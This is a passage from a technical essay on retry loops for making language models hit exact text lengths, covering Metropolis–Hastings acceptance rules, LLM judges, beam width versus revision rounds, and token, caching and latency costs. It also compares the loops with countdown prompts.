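Later attempts are often worse than earlier ones in other tasks too. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) tests AI agents that repeatedly try to improve the data used to train a model. In 23 settings, the agent kept going after reaching its best score. Its final attempt scored lower in 18 of them and matched the best score in the other five.

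In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) studied repairs to mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step. They took ten failed proofs of one theorem and ran five series of up to 32 revisions from each. Some of the failed proofs usually led to a correct proof within a few revisions, and others rarely did. Results also varied between series that started from the same proof, with some succeeding quickly and others moving further from a correct proof. Their system therefore replaces the current proof only when a model judge prefers the revision. The full system solved 12.8 percentage points more theorems than repeated sampling, with 21.9% fewer model calls, though it also combined two models and restarted when it got stuck.

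Liu and colleagues need a judge to compare drafts because a proof with three errors may be closer to correct than a proof with one. When the constraint is a word count, the checker's count already shows which draft is closer to the target.

### The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm draws random samples from a distribution when the user can calculate the relative probability of two options but not the probability of either one. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the first version in 1953, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. At each step, the algorithm proposes a random change to its current option and either accepts the change or keeps the current option.

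If there are only two possible summaries, A and B, and B should come up three times as often as A, the algorithm can accept every proposed move from A to B and one in three proposed moves from B to A. Over a long run, the moves in each direction can balance only if the algorithm spends three times as long on B as on A, which is the required ratio. This balance between every pair of options is called detailed balance. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an acceptance rule that satisfies it keeps the target distribution stable.

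In general, let t(y) be the target probability of draft y, and K(y′|y) the probability that the algorithm proposes y′ when it holds y. It accepts y′ with probability

min(1, [t(y′) × K(y|y′)] / [t(y) × K(y′|y)]).

Any constant that multiplies every t(y) cancels, so only relative values matter. The K terms correct for proposing some moves more often than their reverses. If every move is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the K terms cancel too.

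*Length Value Model* (2026) traces the use of this algorithm for constrained text back to a 2018 system that generated sentences containing given words. When token probabilities are visible, a program can calculate the ratio properly. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) does this for outputs that must follow a grammar, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) does it to improve a model's reasoning.

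### How Gu and colleagues use it

Their target distribution multiplies two quantities, a length score f(y) and the probability a(y) that the model gives the text:

t(y) ∝ f(y) × a(y), with f(y) = 1/|length − target|.

A draft's score is 1 divided by the number of words by which it misses the target, so a draft that misses by 15 words scores 1/15 and one that misses by 4 scores 1/4. When the constraint is a range, the score uses the distance to the nearest limit, and any draft inside the range has an infinite score.

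Gu and colleagues assume that a move and its reverse are equally likely, so the acceptance probability becomes

min(1, [f(y′) × a(y′)] / [f(y) × a(y)]).

A black-box user can't see a(y), so the program has the same model compare the two drafts. For summaries, the model gives each draft up to ten points for coverage, fluency, conciseness, coherence and faithfulness, then returns the new draft's total divided by the old draft's. The program uses this ratio as if it were a(y′)/a(y).

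With a target of 60 words, take an old draft of 75 words with 40 points and a new draft of 64 words with 32 points. The judge ratio is 32/40 = 0.8, and the full ratio is

(1/4 ÷ 1/15) × 0.8 = 3.75 × 0.8 = 3.0.

This is above 1, so the program accepts the new draft. For the reverse move, from 64 words to 75, a consistent judge would give 40/32 = 1.25, and the ratio would be (1/15 ÷ 1/4) × 1.25 = 0.33. The program would accept that move one time in three, as with summaries B and A.

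| Move (target 60) | Judge ratio | Full ratio | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 → 64 words | 0.8 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 64 → 75 words | 1.25 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 75 → 76 words | 1 | 0.94 | 94% |
| 61 → 62 words | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 61 → 75 words | 1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 64 → 60 words | any | infinite | 100% |

The rule is lenient when both drafts are far from the target and stricter near it. The judge has little influence on whether the program accepts a large improvement. If a new draft reduces the length from 75 to 64 words, the program can reject it only if the judge's ratio is below 0.27. The program always accepts a draft with exactly 60 words, whatever the judge's ratio, so it doesn't need to call the judge on a passing draft.

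### Where the theory fails

The first problem is that a 60-word draft gets an infinite score. If the model can produce any such draft, the products f(y) × a(y) add up to infinity, and no probability distribution can be proportional to them. Adding a small constant to each miss would fix this. As the constant shrinks towards zero, the target distribution approaches the one that blind resampling already draws from. To sample from the target, the loop would have to keep moving between different 60-word drafts, but it stops at the first one it finds.

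Gu and colleagues also run far too few rounds, allowing five or 15 trials in their main experiments. Metropolis–Hastings guarantees the right proportions only in the long run, and *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) notes that convergence can take exponentially many steps when the space of possible texts is very large.

The judge doesn't estimate a text's probability either. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) notes that the connection between a text's probability and its quality can be weak, although researchers often treat one as a sign of the other. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, one judge's preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is).

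The judge's totals are also on the wrong scale. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences compound. If one of two 80-token drafts has token probabilities 10% lower throughout, its probability is 0.9^80, or about 0.0002, times the other's. Two of the judge's totals out of 50 rarely differ by more than a factor of two. The length score therefore usually outweighs a(y), although a(y) would often outweigh the length score if it used real probabilities.

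The judge's ratio can also depend on the order of the drafts, and Gu and colleagues always show the new one first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Llama 3 8B, one of the models Gu and colleagues used, was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 794 pairs of summaries where Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever came second, and one where it chose whichever came first. When the new draft is shown first, that bias would favour the old one. The bias is much smaller with some models. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), one position's share of wins differed from 50% by 19.2 percentage points with Qwen 3 8B and by 0.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking in both orders and averaging reduces the bias but takes a second call.

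### Why measured feedback breaks the symmetry

Experiments suggest that Gu and colleagues' neutral retry message, which leaves out the measured error, may not make each move as likely as its reverse, although they hoped it would. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (2025), Song, Cao and colleagues gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another. In 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five valid words, and its moves had a clear direction, ending at "ATTITUDE". GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words, and its moves were consistent with detailed balance, but detailed balance allows a model to favour some words over others, so a move and its reverse need not be equally likely.

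Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) use a similar loop to generate training problems in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*. They point out that even when an edit can be reversed, the edit and its reverse may not be equally likely. They write out the correction for this, which their rule omits, and call the rule approximate.

Measured feedback makes the asymmetry much larger. The program prompts the model to shorten whichever draft it is given, so a move from the 75-word draft to the 64-word one is plausible, but the model will almost never make the reverse move. If the first move is 1,000 times as likely as the reverse, the correct ratio is 3.0/1,000 = 0.003, and the exact algorithm would reject this useful revision 99.7% of the time.

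Gu and colleagues justify the feedback as importance sampling. In its usual form, as *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) explains, importance sampling draws from a convenient distribution and gives the samples weights to approximate the target. Let u(y′) be the probability that the neutral message produces y′, and v(y′) the probability that the message with the measured error does (p and q in their paper). They write the acceptance probability as

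[u(y′)/v(y′)] × min(1, t(y′)/t(y)).

They then state that u/v is at most 1 and drop it, which leaves an upper bound on the acceptance probability. But u and v are both probability distributions over the same texts, so each adds up to 1. If u never exceeded v, the two would have to be equal for every text, because any text where u was smaller would bring u's total below 1. So the condition holds for every text only if the feedback has no effect.

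The factor also matters more than it appears to in the derivation. Suppose the feedback makes a particular 60-word draft ten times as likely, so that u/v is 0.1. With the factor included, the model would produce this draft ten times as often but the program would accept it one-tenth as often, so the chance of moving to it would be the same as with the neutral message. All of the speed-up on such moves therefore comes from leaving the factor out. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that accepting more drafts could lower quality, but argue that capable models make this risk almost negligible.

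### What remains of the method

The method can be understood as a guided local search with early stopping. Each round makes a targeted edit to an existing draft, and the length score mostly determines whether the edited draft is kept. The search ends when a draft passes.

The gains from measured feedback don't depend on the derivation, and a draft that passes a sound checker still meets the constraint. But there is no longer reason to expect the passing drafts to appear in the same proportions as they would without the loop. A user who needs those proportions preserved, for example to collect a representative sample of a model's summaries, should use blind resampling.

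When the rounds run out, the published algorithm returns the current draft, even if an earlier one was closer. In the test with up to 100 retries, blind resampling and the acceptance rule with the neutral message both failed on 4–5% of articles, but only blind resampling kept its best draft. Their average deviations were 0.06 and 0.34 words, respectively. Exact matches add nothing to these averages, so the failed summaries must have missed by about 1.3 words with blind resampling and 8.5 with the acceptance rule. Part of this difference may come from the way the drafts were written. A program can avoid returning a worse draft by storing the closest one separately, whichever draft it revises.

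### Testing the acceptance rule

Gu and colleagues compared different retry messages but never ran their loop without the acceptance rule. Xie and Lee (2025) ran it without the rule in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, while testing their own countdown prompt. They gave models 175 combinations of an MT-Bench question and an exact target length, with up to 15 retries. One version used the acceptance rule and produced one candidate per round. Another sent the full conversation history without the rule, and a third combined the rule with the full history. OpenAI's o4-mini scored the quality of the answers.

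| Model | Version | Exact match | Average retries | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | First draft only | 9.7% | 0 | 4.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Acceptance rule | 32.0% | 11.6 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | Full history | 67.4% | 8.2 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | Both | 62.9% | 8.5 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Acceptance rule | 26.9% | 11.7 | 3.82 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Full history | 44.6% | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Both | 46.3% | 9.9 | 6.30 |
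| GPT-4.1 nano | Acceptance rule | 15.4% | 13.4 | 4.96 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Full history | 24.0% | 12.8 | 4.12 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Both | 21.7% | 13.0 | 5.27 |

The fairest test of the rule compares the full history with and without it. Adding the rule changed the exact-match rate by −4.5, +1.7 and −2.3 percentage points for the three models. With 175 cases, the standard error of each difference is about four to five points, so the rule had no detectable effect on length.

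The rule's effect on quality is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 scores the same with and without it, but the two smaller models score 2.6 and 1.2 points higher with it. The judge may have caused these gains, but the scores also vary strangely in other ways, and Xie and Lee give no margins of error. Compared with first drafts, using the full history without the rule raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.9 points but lowered GPT-4.1 mini's by 1.6.

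Adding the history to the acceptance rule raised GPT-4.1's exact-match rate from 32.0% to 62.9%. The temperature settings may explain much of this gain. Xie and Lee used a temperature of 0 for mathematics, coding, reasoning and extraction questions, and 0.1 for two other categories. If the program rejects a draft and keeps only the old one, its next request is the same as the last, and at temperature 0 the reply will usually be nearly the same. A growing history changes the request every time. Independent drafts with a pass rate of 9.7% would reach about 80% in 16 attempts if all questions were equally hard, so the 32.0% rate suggests that many retries added nothing new. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 87.4% with the acceptance rule and no history, in 2.2 retries on average, though its first drafts also passed much more often, at 46.9%.

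The experiment does not closely reproduce the original. Xie and Lee don't print their retry messages, even in the appendix with the detailed results, so it is unclear whether the model received the measured error. They also discarded every candidate above the target length. In the worked example, they would have discarded the 64-word draft, although it was much closer to the target than the 75-word one. The appendix describes an even stricter filter that allows only exact lengths, so the acceptance rule would have no effect before the loop succeeds.

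The tasks differ too. Gu and colleagues tested exact lengths on news summaries and only maximum lengths on MT-Bench. Xie and Lee wrongly say that Gu and colleagues tested only maximum lengths. Xie and Lee also report 92.9% for GPT-4.1 with both features in their text, but 62.9% in their tables. The lower figure is probably right, because they say elsewhere in the text that the best result of any iterative version was 67%.

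Evidence from other kinds of task also favours keeping a new draft only if it improves on the current one. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revise a set of rules for diagnosing breast cancer. Keeping only improvements gave an average test accuracy of 95.9% after 3.3 rounds. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end, gave 94.1% after 6.7 rounds. Li suggests that a capable model already proposes sensible changes within a narrow range, so there are few dead ends to escape. Li ran each method only three times on this task, and notes that accepting worse results may still help on problems with more dead ends.

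For text length, keeping the closest draft is therefore a reasonable default, and it needs no judge. The main risk is that the model may keep returning the same failed revision of that draft. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues start again from new drafts when consecutive rejections reach a quarter of the revision limit. With a limit of eight revisions, they restart after two rejections.

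## Setting beam width and trials, and counting the cost

A program that may use 16 calls on a task can request 16 drafts at once, revise a single draft 15 times, or do something in between. In the published experiments on text length, successive revisions usually achieved more per call than parallel drafts. But parallel drafts are faster, and the cost depends on the length of the prompts as well as the number of calls.

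### Beam width against trials

Gu and colleagues tested both settings on their exact-length news summaries, with measured feedback in each retry. They varied the number of trials from 0 to 5 with the beam width fixed at 16, and varied the beam width from 1 to 16 with the number of trials fixed at five. The table sorts all the results by nominal calls (beam width times trials).

| Beam width × trials | Nominal calls | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
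|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 3.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| 1 × 5 | 5 | 24.6% | 36.4% | 93.3% |
| 2 × 5 | 10 | 38.7% | 47.2% | 98.9% |
| 16 × 1 | 16 | 25.4% | 48.3% | 86.4% |
| 4 × 5 | 20 | 57.1% | 55.8% | 99.7% |
| 16 × 2 | 32 | 52.8% | 64.8% | 99.2% |
| 8 × 5 | 40 | 72.6% | 67.2% | 100.0% |
| 16 × 3 | 48 | 70.6% | 68.4% | 99.8% |
| 16 × 4 | 64 | 79.1% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| 16 × 5 | 80 | 86.4% | 78.6% | 100.0% |

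For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, adding rounds improved results more per call than adding width. Llama 3.1 reached 93.3% with one revision per round for five rounds, but 86.4% with 16 revisions in one round. Qwen 2.5 did better with four drafts over five rounds than with 16 drafts over two, although the second setting used 60% more calls. It also did slightly better with eight drafts over five rounds than with 16 over three.

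The results for Llama 3 are less clear. Its success rate rises almost steadily with the number of nominal calls, so width and rounds appear to have helped about equally. But that depends on how many first drafts each run used, which is unclear from the paper. With no trials, the width-16 runs have the same success rates as a single first draft. If the program had started with 16 drafts, Llama 3.1 should have had a success rate of about 70% at that point. Yet Gu and colleagues say they set the beam width to one in another experiment because a wider beam starts with a batch of first drafts, so the figures for zero trials may just repeat the single-draft baseline.

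If wider beams start with a batch of drafts, the 16 × 2 and 8 × 5 settings each use 48 calls for drafts, and Llama 3 did slightly better with 8 × 5, which has more rounds (67.2% against 64.8%). If every run starts with one draft, 16 × 2 uses 33 calls and 8 × 5 uses 41, and neither has a clear advantage. The result for Llama 3.1 holds either way, because 1 × 5 uses six calls and 16 × 1 uses at least 17.

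One round of 16 revisions fixed as many summaries as about four successive single revisions would for Llama 3.1, five for Qwen 2.5 and eight for Llama 3, assuming each single revision succeeds at the model's average rate. One likely reason the round was worth fewer than 16 successive revisions is that all 16 answer the same kind of request about a similar draft, so they tend to fail together. A second round can start from a draft closer to the target.

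Nominal call counts also don't account for early stopping, which reduces calls more for narrow beams. If the program stops as soon as a draft passes, the 1 × 5 setting uses about 3.1 calls per article with Llama 3.1. The 16 × 1 setting averages nearly 16 even if it starts with one draft, because 92% of first drafts fail and each failure triggers the full round.

Gu and colleagues point out that more trials take more time, while wider beams take more memory. Someone running a model on their own hardware may have enough spare memory for a wide beam, but a model provider charges for every draft.

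### Three drafts per round

In Retkowski and Waibel's sampled revisions, which test a moderate width, Llama 3 8B writes three drafts per round and the program revises the one closest to the target. The table shows the share of summaries within 10% of the target after each round, with single-draft revisions at 150 characters for comparison.

| Revision rounds | Three drafts, 150 characters | Three drafts, 50 tokens | Three drafts, 200 words | One draft, 150 characters |
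|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 2.2% | 52.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 46.8% | 26.9% | 87.8% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 62.8% | 96.4% | 32.6% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 77.4% | 98.6% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 84.6% | 99.4% | 54.1% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 88.8% | 99.6% | 61.7% |

With a 150-character target and a maximum of six drafts, counting revisions, six blind drafts gave a pass rate of 28.4%, three drafts followed by three revisions gave 46.8%, and one draft followed by five revisions gave 61.7%. The three methods ranked in the same order for every character and token target in the study. Starting with one draft also used fewer calls than starting with three, averaging 4.4 against 5.5 at 150 characters, because it could stop after any draft.

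With a larger budget, the main benefit of width is speed. After the first revision, each further single revision at 150 characters fixed about 17% of the remaining failures. If that rate continued, it would take about 15 drafts in a row to match the 91.8% that sampled revisions reached in six rounds of three. Single drafts would average about 6.3 calls and groups of three about 8.9, so a user would use roughly 40% more calls to cut the longest wait from 15 rounds to six.

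A width of three also seems to waste fewer drafts than a width of 16. Three independent tries, each with a 17% chance of success, would fix 43% of the remaining failures per round, and the sampled revisions fixed 32% to 42%.

A better first prompt can still save more model calls than adjusting either setting. Converting the 150-character limit into a word limit gave Llama 3 a pass rate of 83.7% with three drafts and no revisions, slightly higher than sampled revisions achieved with up to 12 drafts.

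### When a larger budget helps little

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) compares several methods under caps of 20 and 60 outputs. Each output was a list of three films or TV shows for a simulated user with hidden requirements, such as sports programmes from the 1980s. Some methods received feedback after each list that identified the requirements it had broken.

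| Method | Success, 20 outputs | Success, 60 outputs | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 73% | 86% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt with the last eight exchanges | 38% | 48% | 36 | 21,275 |
| Self-Refine with the last eight exchanges | 37% | 42% | 76 | 62,133 |
| Reflexion | 35% | 37% | 42 | 25,845 |
| Blind sampling | 17% | 21% | 60 | 13,479 |

The calls and tokens are averages per user for runs with a cap of 60. TRACE, which the study introduces, treats each requirement named in the feedback as a guess. It tests the guess with several lists that satisfy it, and keeps it only if no reply contradicts it. In these runs, TRACE used ordinary code to draw titles from a catalogue, while the other methods used the small model Qwen3-4B. Its lead therefore suggests that a model may be unnecessary when a program can search the possible answers directly, but doesn't show that one way of prompting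 is better than another.

The Qwen3-4B results are more relevant to setting a retry limit. Tripling the limit raised success by only two to ten percentage points. Blind sampling's success rate rose from 17% within 20 outputs to 21% within 60. It would have reached 43% if all users had been equally easy to satisfy.

The best setting for TRACE also changed with the cap on outputs. With up to 20 outputs, it succeeded for 78% of users when it tested each guess three times and for 73% when it tested five times. With up to 60, the rates were 77% and 86%. With only 100 users, the difference at 20 outputs could be chance, but it makes sense to run a pilot with the cap planned for real use.

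### Average calls with early stopping

The maximum number of calls can be much higher than the average. Suppose a program requests one draft per round, stops at the first draft that passes, and allows five retries. 8% of first drafts pass, and each revision with measured feedback has a 60% chance of passing.

| Call | Chance that the program makes it | Share of tasks finished after it |
|---|---|---|
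| First draft | 100% | 8.0% |
| Retry 1 | 92.0% | 63.2% |
| Retry 2 | 36.8% | 85.3% |
| Retry 3 | 14.7% | 94.1% |
| Retry 4 | 5.9% | 97.6% |
| Retry 5 | 2.4% | 99.1% |

Adding up the middle column gives the average number of calls:

1 + 0.92 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴) = 2.5.

The loop therefore succeeds on 99% of tasks, with an average of 2.5 calls and a maximum of six. Blind resampling with the same maximum succeeds on 39% and averages 4.9 calls. Dividing calls by successes gives 2.5 calls per passing summary with feedback and 12.5 without. The latter equals 1/p, where p is the probability that a single blind sample passes.

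Raising the cap adds few model calls in this example because few tasks reach the last retries. The fifth retry adds only 0.024 calls per task. A low cap saves calls mainly when most tasks keep failing.

The result depends heavily on the 60% rate. In Gu and colleagues' five-round experiment, Llama 3.1's rate was about 41%, which would give 3.1 calls and 93% success. Qwen 2.5's was about 5%, which would give 5.2 calls and 29% success, worse than blind resampling at p = 0.08. Success is also likely to be somewhat below 99% if some tasks are harder than others.

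### From calls to tokens

Providers usually charge by the token, and calls can differ greatly in length. In the film experiment, 60 blind calls used fewer tokens than 36 calls that included the last eight exchanges. Self-Refine generated about as many lists as the simple prompt with feedback, but it also generated a critique of nearly every one. That doubled the calls and nearly tripled the tokens, without raising the success rate.

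*Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification* (Teuber and Beckert, 2025) counts input and output tokens together. If the original prompt has I tokens and each draft has O, n blind calls use n(I + O) tokens. Resending the whole history on each retry, with retry messages of R tokens each, adds (O + R) × n(n − 1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of n.

Feedback makes prompts longer, and the extra tokens can cancel out a small benefit. Teuber and Beckert had GPT-4o write missing annotations for Java programs so that KeY, a verification tool, could try to prove the programs correct. Over ten attempts, retrying with KeY's feedback had about the same success rate as starting again without it. Per token, starting again did clearly better early on for one of the two kinds of task and possibly better for the other.

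They also compared 50 blind samples per task with five fresh starts of ten feedback steps each. Feedback solved 32 of 41 tasks and blind sampling solved 30. GPT-4o solved one of the two extra tasks on a first attempt, before any feedback, so that success may have been luck. By the formulas, feedback could use up to 225(O + R) more tokens per task. With a 1,000-token prompt, 300-token drafts and 100-token retry messages, feedback could use up to 155,000 tokens per task, compared with 65,000 for blind sampling.

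Judge calls add to the total number of model calls and are easy to overlook. Llama 3.1 averaged 2.4 retries on news summaries, or 3.4 calls with the first draft, not counting judge calls. Using a judge to compare every revision with its predecessor would raise the average to 5.8 calls, or about 4.9 if drafts that pass skip the comparison.

### From calls to waiting time

Generating drafts in parallel saves time but not money. Rounds run one after another, and each takes as long as its slowest draft.

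*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the 2026 release of Claude Opus 5, reports that the model writes 52.8 tokens per second. At that speed, a 60-word summary of about 80 tokens takes 1.5 seconds per draft, so 2.5 rounds take about four seconds and six rounds about nine. A 1,500-token text takes 28 seconds per draft, so 2.5 rounds take about 71 seconds and six rounds nearly three minutes. These figures exclude the time spent reading the prompt, any reasoning, and network delays.

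The next table uses the pass rates from the early-stopping example, 8% for first drafts and 60% for revisions, and changes the number of parallel drafts.

| First drafts | Revisions per retry round | Average calls | Average rounds | Tasks needing more than three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 14.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.9 | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 6.9 | 1.7 | under 0.1% |

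Requesting two revisions at a time increases the number of calls by about a quarter and nearly eliminates the slowest cases. Extra first drafts are a poor use of calls here because so few pass. The table assumes that parallel revisions succeed or fail independently, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that rounds with many parallel revisions do worse than the table shows.

Users can also pay for speed directly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. In the table, going from one revision per round to four roughly doubles the number of calls but shortens the average task only from 2.5 rounds to 1.9. For about the same added cost, fast mode therefore reduces the average wait more, at least when writing takes up most of the time. Parallel revisions do more to limit the number of rounds in the worst cases.

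### From calls to money

Take a 10,000-token document, an 80-token summary and a 40-token retry message. Anthropic's *Pricing* page, as it stood in early December 2026, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The first call costs

10,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 80 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.0416,

or 4.16 cents. Almost all of this pays for reading the document. A retry costs slightly more because it also includes the old draft and the feedback.

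Prompt caching stores the processed beginning of a prompt so later calls can reuse it at a discount. It doesn't store the reply, so new drafts still vary. For Opus 5.5, writing a prompt to a five-minute cache costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20. The table uses these prices for the early-stopping example, with one draft per round and up to five retries.

| Cost with Claude Opus 5.5 | Without caching | With caching |
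|---|---|---|
| First call | 4.2 cents | 5.2 cents |
| Each retry with feedback | 4.2 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Average per document, feedback | 10.5 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Average per document, blind resampling | 20.5 cents | 6.6 cents |
| Per passing summary, feedback | 10.6 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Per passing summary, blind resampling | 52.0 cents | 16.7 cents |

Caching cuts the cost of the feedback loop by 45%. It helps blind resampling even more, because that method makes more calls with the same prompt, but the feedback loop still costs much less per passing summary.

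Caching loses money when retries are rare. Writing the document to the cache adds 25% to its price on the first call, and each later call saves 95% of the document's normal price. For Opus 5.5, caching therefore saves money only if the average number of retries is above 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. If 90% of first drafts pass, leaving caching off is cheaper.

To be cached, the document also has to come before anything that changes between calls and meet a minimum length, which is 512 tokens for Opus 5. Parallel calls may each be billed at the full cache-writing price if they start before the first one has filled the cache, so it can be cheaper to request one draft first and then request revisions in parallel.

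Using a judge can cancel much of the saving from caching. Gu and colleagues' judging prompt starts with different instructions from the drafting prompt, so it couldn't reuse the cached document. One comparison of two summaries would cost about 4.5 cents, more than ten times as much as a cached retry. Even if the program called the judge only for failed revisions, the average cost with caching would rise from 5.8 to 8.5 cents.

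Reasoning can cost more than the document. Providers generally bill reasoning tokens as output, so 2,000 of them would add 4 cents to every call, and caching doesn't reduce that charge. Reasoning may still be worth paying for if it greatly raises the pass rate, but comparing the costs requires token counts from a pilot.

Anthropic also takes 50% off input and output prices for batch processing, where replies arrive later. A user with thousands of documents could submit all the first drafts as one batch, check them, and submit the failures as the next batch. The feedback loop then costs about 5.3 cents per document without caching. A five-minute cache may well expire between batches, and a one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price to write.

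The choice of model can matter more than any of these settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one-fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. With the same pass rates, the uncached loop would cost about a quarter of a cent per document with Haiku, compared with 10.5 cents with Opus and 21 cents with Claude Fable 5.2. Pass rates differ between models, but 40 Haiku drafts cost the same as one Opus draft. Even if Haiku's pass rate were only 8%, at least one of those 40 drafts would pass 96% of the time, assuming all documents were equally easy. The user would still have to check that Haiku's summaries are good enough.

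### Choosing the settings from a pilot

A pilot run can replace the assumed pass rates with measured ones. The procedure below starts with one draft per round, because early stopping then wastes the fewest calls.

1. Collect about 100 typical inputs and generate one draft for each. Revise every failed draft with the planned feedback message, up to five times, and record the round in which each input passes. At the rates in the early-stopping example, this takes about 250 calls.
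2. For each possible cap, calculate the success rate and the average number of calls. The average is 1 plus the share of inputs still unsolved before each retry.
3. Work out how many calls each retry round needs per additional success, and set the cap where another success is no longer worth the price.
4. If the loop is too slow, take the drafts that failed and request two or three parallel revisions of each. Count how often at least one passes, since the formula for independent drafts may be too optimistic.
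5. Convert the calls into money and seconds, using the token counts and response times from the pilot. Include any judge calls.
6. Test the chosen settings on new inputs.

Retkowski and Waibel's figures for 200-word summaries illustrate the third step. For each retry round, the table gives the number of calls per 100 transcripts, the number of summaries that newly pass, and the ratio between them.

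| Retry | Revision: calls | New passes | Calls per new pass | Blind: calls | New passes | Calls per new pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5 | 29.0 | 2.5 | 71.3 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 43.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 24.7 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 46.9 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 34.7 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

The fifth revision still produced one passing summary for every 3.4 calls, so there was no strong reason to stop there. Blind resampling already took more calls than that per passing summary at the first retry, and the number doubled by the fifth. If an editor could fix a near miss for less than seven calls cost, it would make sense to stop blind resampling after the third retry, while revision could continue.

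Estimates for the later rounds are rough, because few inputs get that far. If 15 of 100 inputs remain after three revisions and five of them pass on the fourth, the measured pass rate is 33%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 15% to 58%. A user who needs a precise cap for the hardest inputs should collect more of them. Otherwise, setting the cap one or two rounds higher than the pilot suggests is reasonable, since early stopping means the extra rounds add few model calls when most inputs have already passed.

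## How the loop compares with one-pass methods

The loop needs extra calls because first drafts often fail. One-pass methods change how the model writes so that the first draft is more likely to pass. A countdown prompt makes the model number its words, and works with any black-box model. Giving the model a running count of the draft's length as it writes requires control over generation. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would make JSON invalid, but a black-box user can use it only if the provider offers it.

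### The countdown prompt

Xie and Lee's prompt tells the model to put a numbered marker before every word, starting at the target and ending at zero. With a target of six words, the output might be:

`<6>Council <5>approves <4>new <3>bridge <2>over <1>river. <0>`

A program then deletes the markers. The prompt also sets out rules, such as lowering the number by exactly one each time and writing nothing after the zero. It includes a correct example and three typical mistakes.

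With the countdown markers, the model only has to subtract one from the last number instead of counting words. When Xie and Lee asked eleven models how many words were in a short sentence, accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words but averaged below 20% for sentences of ten.

The table shows GPT-4.1's results on the 175 combinations of question and exact length that Xie and Lee also used to test loops. The loop shown is the one with the highest exact match, which kept the full history and had no acceptance rule.

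| Method, GPT-4.1 | Exact match | Extra calls | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 9.7% | 0 | 4.84 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 0 | 4.06 |
| Draft, then countdown | 66.9% | 0 | 5.33 |
| Loop | 67.4% | 8.2 | 5.78 |

The countdown alone had the highest exact match and the lowest quality score, though with 175 cases its exact-match lead over the loop could be due to chance. In the "draft, then countdown" version, the model writes an ordinary answer and then rewrites it with markers in the same reply, and the program discards the first answer. This version matched the loop on length and recovered much of the lost quality, with one call instead of about nine.

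The comparison may be unfair to the loop because its retry messages may not have included the measured error. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave models measured feedback, the best ones reached exact word counts about 99% of the time. Xie and Lee tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show how much a countdown would help those newer models.

The paper also reports inconsistent figures for its main result. The abstract puts GPT-4.1's exact match on this test above 95%. The text gives 96.3% in one place and 74.9% in another, and two tables give 74.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the text gives 79.8% and the table gives 40.6%, so parts of the text may describe different runs. The lower figures are safer for planning.

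### Where the countdown works and where it fails

On short news summaries, GPT-4.1 came close to the headline figure when the target was the length of a reference summary, with an exact-match rate of about 96%. The rate was 85.8% for 50-word and 81.5% for 120-word summaries, compared with 18.1% and 9.8% for a plain instruction. The gain at the reference length is less certain, because one table reports 72.3% for the plain instruction and another reports 30.4%.

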